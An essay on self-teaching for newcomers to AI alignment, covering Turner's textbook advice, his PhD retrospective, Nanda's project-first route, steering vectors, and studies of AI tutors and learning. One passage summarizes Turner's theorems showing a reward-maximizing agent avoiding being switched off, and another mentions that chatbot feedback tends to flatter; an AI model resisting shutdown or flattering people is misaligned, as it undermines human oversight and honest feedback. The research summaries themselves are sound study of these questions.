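A reader can get mixed practice from a single book. In *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*, Hartwig and Rohrer suggest picking one problem from each of several earlier sections, such as number 19 on page 37 and number 21 on page 117. They think some grouped practice is useful when a skill is new, but that at least a third of the problems should be mixed. Students get more of the mixed problems wrong and need to see the solutions afterwards, so books with solutions are better for people studying alone.

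### When to stop

Turner used to finish every book because he was afraid of missing a crucial concept. He now thinks this fear was misplaced, because crucial concepts turn up everywhere, as force does in physics. He recommends following the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, by getting 80% of the benefit from the key 20%, 30% or 40% of the concepts and exercises, and then moving on.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the advice depends on choosing the right parts to read. If 30% of a book provides 80% of its value, a person can read the best parts of three books in less time than it takes to finish one, and gain 2.4 times as much. If they choose their 30% at random, they will gain only about 90% as much from three books as from finishing one. Beginners often can't tell which parts matter, but Turner says that readers develop a taste for this over time and can ask an expert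 in the meantime.

Readers who skip something important will also tend to find out while reading a harder book, when they have two things to learn at once. They can fix this by going back to the easier book and reading the section they skipped.

Turner also wanted to finish textbooks because it would make him look good. Having read ten textbooks is more impressive on a résumé than having read large parts of some and a little of others. He now often asks himself whether he is doing something partly for show. Sometimes he is, and he does it anyway, because he doesn't think wanting to look good is always bad.

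Adam Zerner, who had doubted the value of Anki, objected that readers often come to understand the central ideas by working through the details. In calculus, for example, a continuous function on a closed interval (one that includes its endpoints) always reaches a maximum. A reader can memorize this in a minute, but they won't see why the interval has to be closed until they try *f*(*x*) = *x* on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, where the function gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. Zerner's objection is a reason to work through short examples like this one, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to read the last five chapters.

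adamShimi defended the last chapters. He reads an advanced textbook to get a map of the field, so that he knows where to look when he needs something, and for that purpose the later chapters are useful as long as he doesn't spend 20 hours on them. He studies closely only the parts in which he wants real skill. Turner agreed and edited his essay, which now advises against *completing* a textbook. He explained that he meant some combination of not doing all the exercises and not learning every single concept. After this change the two hardly disagree, and a reader can follow both by skimming the whole book and studying a part of it.

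A third reader, Quinn, was concerned about skipping the hardest exercises. Turner replied that he does every fifth exercise. This rule helps because readers who pick exercises by number can't avoid the difficult ones. For example, if a set of twenty exercises gets harder as it goes on, they will still do the last and hardest one.

Rohrer and Taylor found some support for doing fewer exercises. In a second experiment on counting orderings, one group solved three practice problems in a single session and another solved nine. The extra six made no difference: both groups scored just under 70% after a week and just under 30% after four. But all nine problems were of the same kind, so the result justifies skipping repetitions, not skipping hard problems that call for a new idea.

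### Starting from a paper instead

adamShimi thought that anyone who really wanted to apply the Pareto principle should begin with research papers. They would write down everything in a paper that they didn't know and then look it up in textbooks. This settles the question of which parts matter, because the reader studies only what the paper uses.

Zerner had tried working backwards from a paper he wanted to understand, and found it disorienting. If a paper relies on three unfamiliar ideas, each of which relies on three more, and so on, the reader has 12 ideas to learn after two steps and 39 after three. The reader also meets them in the reverse of the order a textbook would use. Turner's advice about easier books is meant to prevent this.

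AllAmericanBreakfast had a better experience working backwards from optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light, to how neurons fire and a family of receptor proteins, and then to the molecules involved. But AllAmericanBreakfast was reviewing these subjects. Working backwards is therefore a good way to choose what to review or to fill a few gaps. Someone who has never studied the subjects behind a paper will probably do better starting with an easy textbook on one of them.

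## How newcomers have used the advice, and what textbooks leave out

Nobody appears to have measured whether people who follow Turner's advice learn more than people who don't. There are only scattered links and comments. LessWrong lists 17 later posts and comments that link to *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*: six from 2021, three from 2022, four from 2023, none from 2024, and two each from 2025 and 2026. One is the results page of the annual review, and another is a duplicate, because its author also published the post elsewhere. Five have Anki or spaced repetition in the title, which makes flashcards the most common subject.

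### What readers did with it

Alex Altair wrote in his review that the essay still affected his behavior almost two years later. He rarely thought of the essay itself, but he would remind himself that it's good to read several textbooks at once and not necessarily finish them.

Jacques Thibodeau, who wanted to catch up quickly and contribute more to AI alignment, commented in January 2023. He had tried spaced repetition before, but had either made more cards than he could review or failed to form the habit. He was now building a system around mind maps, which he thought most people draw badly because they never practise. He kept flashcards as a last resort for things that can only be learned by rote. He kept his alignment notes on one very large page, under headings such as jargon he didn't understand, questions to answer and different people's views, and gradually used them to fill in a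 section on the core of the problem. He was 31% of the way through a course on the new study skills and expected them to take about a year of practice, so he was mostly describing what he planned to do.

*How I Learn From Textbooks*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, calls Turner's essay excellent, but its author couldn't keep up the Anki habit either. The author skims a passage, guesses what it means, and then checks the guess against the text. The author then asks a wider question, such as why chapter 4 has to come before chapter 5, and leaves practice problems until the concepts fit together. Guessing before reading is somewhat like active recall, but postponing the problems is risky because a reader who never gets round to them may mistake understanding the subject for being able to use it.

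All three readers therefore skipped the recommendation Turner considers most important. They are too few to show how most readers fared, and someone who happily reviews cards for years has little reason to post about it.

People still think the essay is worth sharing five years later, though the links to it don't show that anyone has changed how they study. In July 2025, a computer science undergraduate asked career advisers how to succeed in AI safety as a largely self-directed learner. The question came up in an "ask me anything" thread on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. One adviser replied that it was often a matter of trying things and seeing what worked, and recommended a piece by a Google DeepMind safety researcher. This was almost certainly Turner's essay, which a comment in the thread links to. The announcement of a reading group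 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, linked to the essay on 24 March 2026, and so did a comment on a LessWrong user's page of short posts that April.

### Turner's second thoughts

By the summer of 2021, a few months after he published his advice, Turner had begun to doubt his reasons for reading so much mathematics. He explains why in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, written when he finished his doctorate in 2022. He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, who knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity and information theory, and he felt he "owed a debt" until he could match their knowledge. He also used a list of prerequisites to decide what to do next, and would have felt adrift without one.

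In the summer of 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that Turner try a harder task, writing out an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner was uncomfortable with the idea because he didn't know where the pieces would go, and he put it off because it seemed more sensible to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalization and thought he should have done the exercise anyway, since nobody ever feels ready for it. Thibodeau's page of notes did begin with that task.

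Turner still lists learning a lot of mathematics among the things he is proud of, and he used it. In 2019 he suspected he could prove that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, a claim that alignment researchers had mostly argued informally. For example, suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off, which leaves it in one final state for good, or stay on and choose among three other final states. If each of the four states has a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid being switched off in three cases out of four.

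Turner also defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R* is a randomly drawn reward function, *V*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts each later step. If the agent can move from *s* to any of *n* final states and stay there, it will choose the one with the largest reward, *M*, and collect γ*M* + γ²*M* + ... = γ*M*/(1 − γ) after leaving *s*. The factor in front cancels the fraction, so the power of *s* is the average value of *M*. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 that average is *n*/(*n* + 1), or ½ with one option and ¾ with three. More options mean more power.

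Turner's thesis contained 281 theorems, and a leading machine learning conference selected two of his papers on power-seeking and side effects for special presentation. But in 2022 he concluded that he should have stopped working on both topics much earlier. A commenter disagreed about power-seeking, saying they had often sent machine learning researchers to Turner's paper because a formal conference paper persuades them better than an informal essay.

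By October 2024 Turner had a more specific objection. His proofs concern agents that act optimally for a given reward. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a system during training, and the trained system doesn't necessarily aim for it. He sometimes fantasized about retracting one of the papers because it might mislead people about what training produces. The problem was his choice of what to model, which he made while avoiding the end-to-end picture. The theorems are correct, so knowing more analysis wouldn't have revealed the problem.

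He also wrote that month that between 2018 and 2021 he had expected AI to take longer to develop, through robotics and agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds. Instead, the field advanced through models that learn from language. He had switched to experiments at the end of 2022, partly because the field was moving so quickly.

The technique he is now best known for needs very little mathematics. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, or vector. Turner's team took the vector **h** that a model produced for the word "Love", subtracted the one for "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference to the model's internal state while it wrote:

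**h**(new) = **h**(old) + *c*(**h**("Love") − **h**("Hate")).

The output became more positive. Researchers call the difference a steering vector, and Turner counts dozens of follow-up papers. The formula only adds and scales vectors, which any linear algebra textbook teaches at the start. The difficult part was thinking of the experiment and running it. Turner first tried it on a small network that moved a mouse through a maze, and found that subtracting a "cheese" vector made the mouse ignore the cheese.

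A comment on Turner's retrospective suggests that he had misjudged what he lacked, though his years of mathematics may have given him the confidence to think in vectors, and nobody can know how his career would have gone without them. The commenter loved studying science and knew more of it than Christiano did, but when they offered him an analogy from science, he tended to know the same fact already from computer science or applied mathematics. They guessed that those two subjects would have been more useful per hour of study. They also reported that Nate Soares, whose reading list Turner had followed, had learned a lot of physics and found it not that helpful for his research. They advised young people to lean towards what seems relevant but give some time to whatever excites them, since people learn exciting material much faster.

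### What newcomers are advised to do now

In the spring of 2018, when Turner was reading a textbook a month, the usual alternative to self-teaching was a degree. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) summarizes the advice of Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind. He told students to take a first degree in computer science and mathematics, choose the harder courses, publish a paper and then do a doctorate in machine learning. Turner's preference for easy books doesn't quite contradict this, because a student on a hard course has a teacher and classmates who can help.

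Seven years later, Neel Nanda proposed a much faster route. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. In September 2025 he advised newcomers who already know some programming and the basic ideas of machine learning to divide their time like this:

| Stage | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | Coding a small language model from scratch, learning a few standard techniques, reading some papers |
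| Mini-projects | About two to four weeks | Throwaway experiments of one to five days each |
| Larger projects | Open-ended | Research in sprints of one or two weeks, with more care over choosing questions and writing up |

Nanda's plan includes no period of textbook study. He warns against spending months on papers before writing any code, a mistake he considers common among academic types. He advises learners to start research early, notice what they don't know, and go back to learn it. One of his first exercises is to build a steering vector, a technique Turner's team popularized. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the model's internal vectors for each set, subtracts one average from the other, and checks whether adding the result makes the model's writing happier. Nanda schedules this exercise for a beginner's first month, while Turner reached steering vectors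 in his fifth year of alignment work.

Mini-projects also teach things that a textbook can't. Textbook exercises have answers, and the author has chosen them because the chapter's methods work on them. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. He tells beginners to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to spend at least an hour after each mini-project reviewing what went wrong. He also warns that they can feel convinced of a hypothesis that is false, so they should look for experiments that could refute it.

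Nanda's advice is for one field, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because experiments need few resources and give results quickly. But other guidance is similar. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends 67 resources, including coding courses, lists of open problems, hackathons and ten fellowships, most of which offer mentors. None is a mathematics textbook. Two of the courses are ARENA, which teaches the programming side of alignment research, and BlueDot Impact's introduction to alignment. The fellowships still include the internship that drew Turner into the field.

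The advice still includes mathematics. Nanda and Smith, in a guide to the prerequisites for interpretability, put linear algebra first and want the learner to understand it deeply and intuitively. They suggest either a series of animated videos or *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that Turner reviewed in 2018. They also think that most people wildly overestimate the skills they need. Deeper study makes more sense for someone who wants to work on agent foundations, which involves proving theorems about idealized reasoners and decision-makers and descends from the research MIRI's guide was written for. Researchers in that field produce proofs, so they can't do the work without logic, probability and analysis. Someone who wants to run experiments on language models can begin with linear algebra, some probability and calculus, and a lot of programming.

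Advisers also insist that newcomers get criticism early. In *AMA*, a student with a self-study journal on LessWrong asked for comments on his plan to work up to research worth funding. The adviser praised his ambition but couldn't find any work in a form that people could respond to, and wondered whether he was trying too hard to finish things completely. The student did have a paper online but had forgotten to mention it. During his doctorate, Turner worried so much about harsh criticism that he tried to make his posts defensible, when he could have shared half-formed ideas and learned from people's objections.

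Replacing textbooks with courses doesn't stop people from feeling behind, though. Within about a year, another person in the same thread had finished BlueDot's course and nearly all of ARENA's, helped to teach ARENA's material, given a talk and joined a research program. They were still scared that they hadn't done enough to leave their job and seek funding. The adviser suggested that they also apply for jobs, since they might already be a good fit for some. Neither this person's list of courses nor Turner's debt to other thinkers had a set end point.

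### Studying with an AI tutor

Current AI models can explain and prove most textbook mathematics. A learner who worries, as Turner did, about having no teacher can now have every proof marked within seconds. Nanda recommends a version of this in which the learner explains a technique in their own words to a model given a survey of the field, asks what is wrong, and repeats until the explanation is right. Because models' feedback tends to be flattering, he suggests telling the model that somebody else wrote the explanation and that it seems a bit off. *How I Learn From Textbooks* describes using ChatGPT in early 2023 to pin down confusions through dialogue, while distrusting its facts.

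The danger is that the same model will also do the exercise. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, or with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

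*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, also from 2025, reports a more encouraging result from a Harvard trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues. In the trial, 194 physics students studied one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, with the order for each group chosen at random. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. However, the instructors had designed the tutor carefully, giving it worked solutions and having it take students through one step at a time. The researchers also tested students right after the lesson, while in several of the experiments on active recall, the differences between methods changed or appeared only after a week or more.

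Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied people closer to Turner's readers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group didn't complete the tasks significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But the participants chose how to use it, so the more able or curious ones may have asked for more explanations.

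A learner who gets the solution from a chatbot is in the same position as the Budapest students who only watched their teacher solve the problems. Someone stuck on the integral of *x* log *x* could instead ask which rule for derivatives might help, try again, and only then show the chatbot their attempt. They should solve a similar integral a week later without the chatbot, because by then they may have forgotten an answer that seemed obvious on the screen. None of the three trials lasted long enough to show whether people who study this way for years would still need flashcards.
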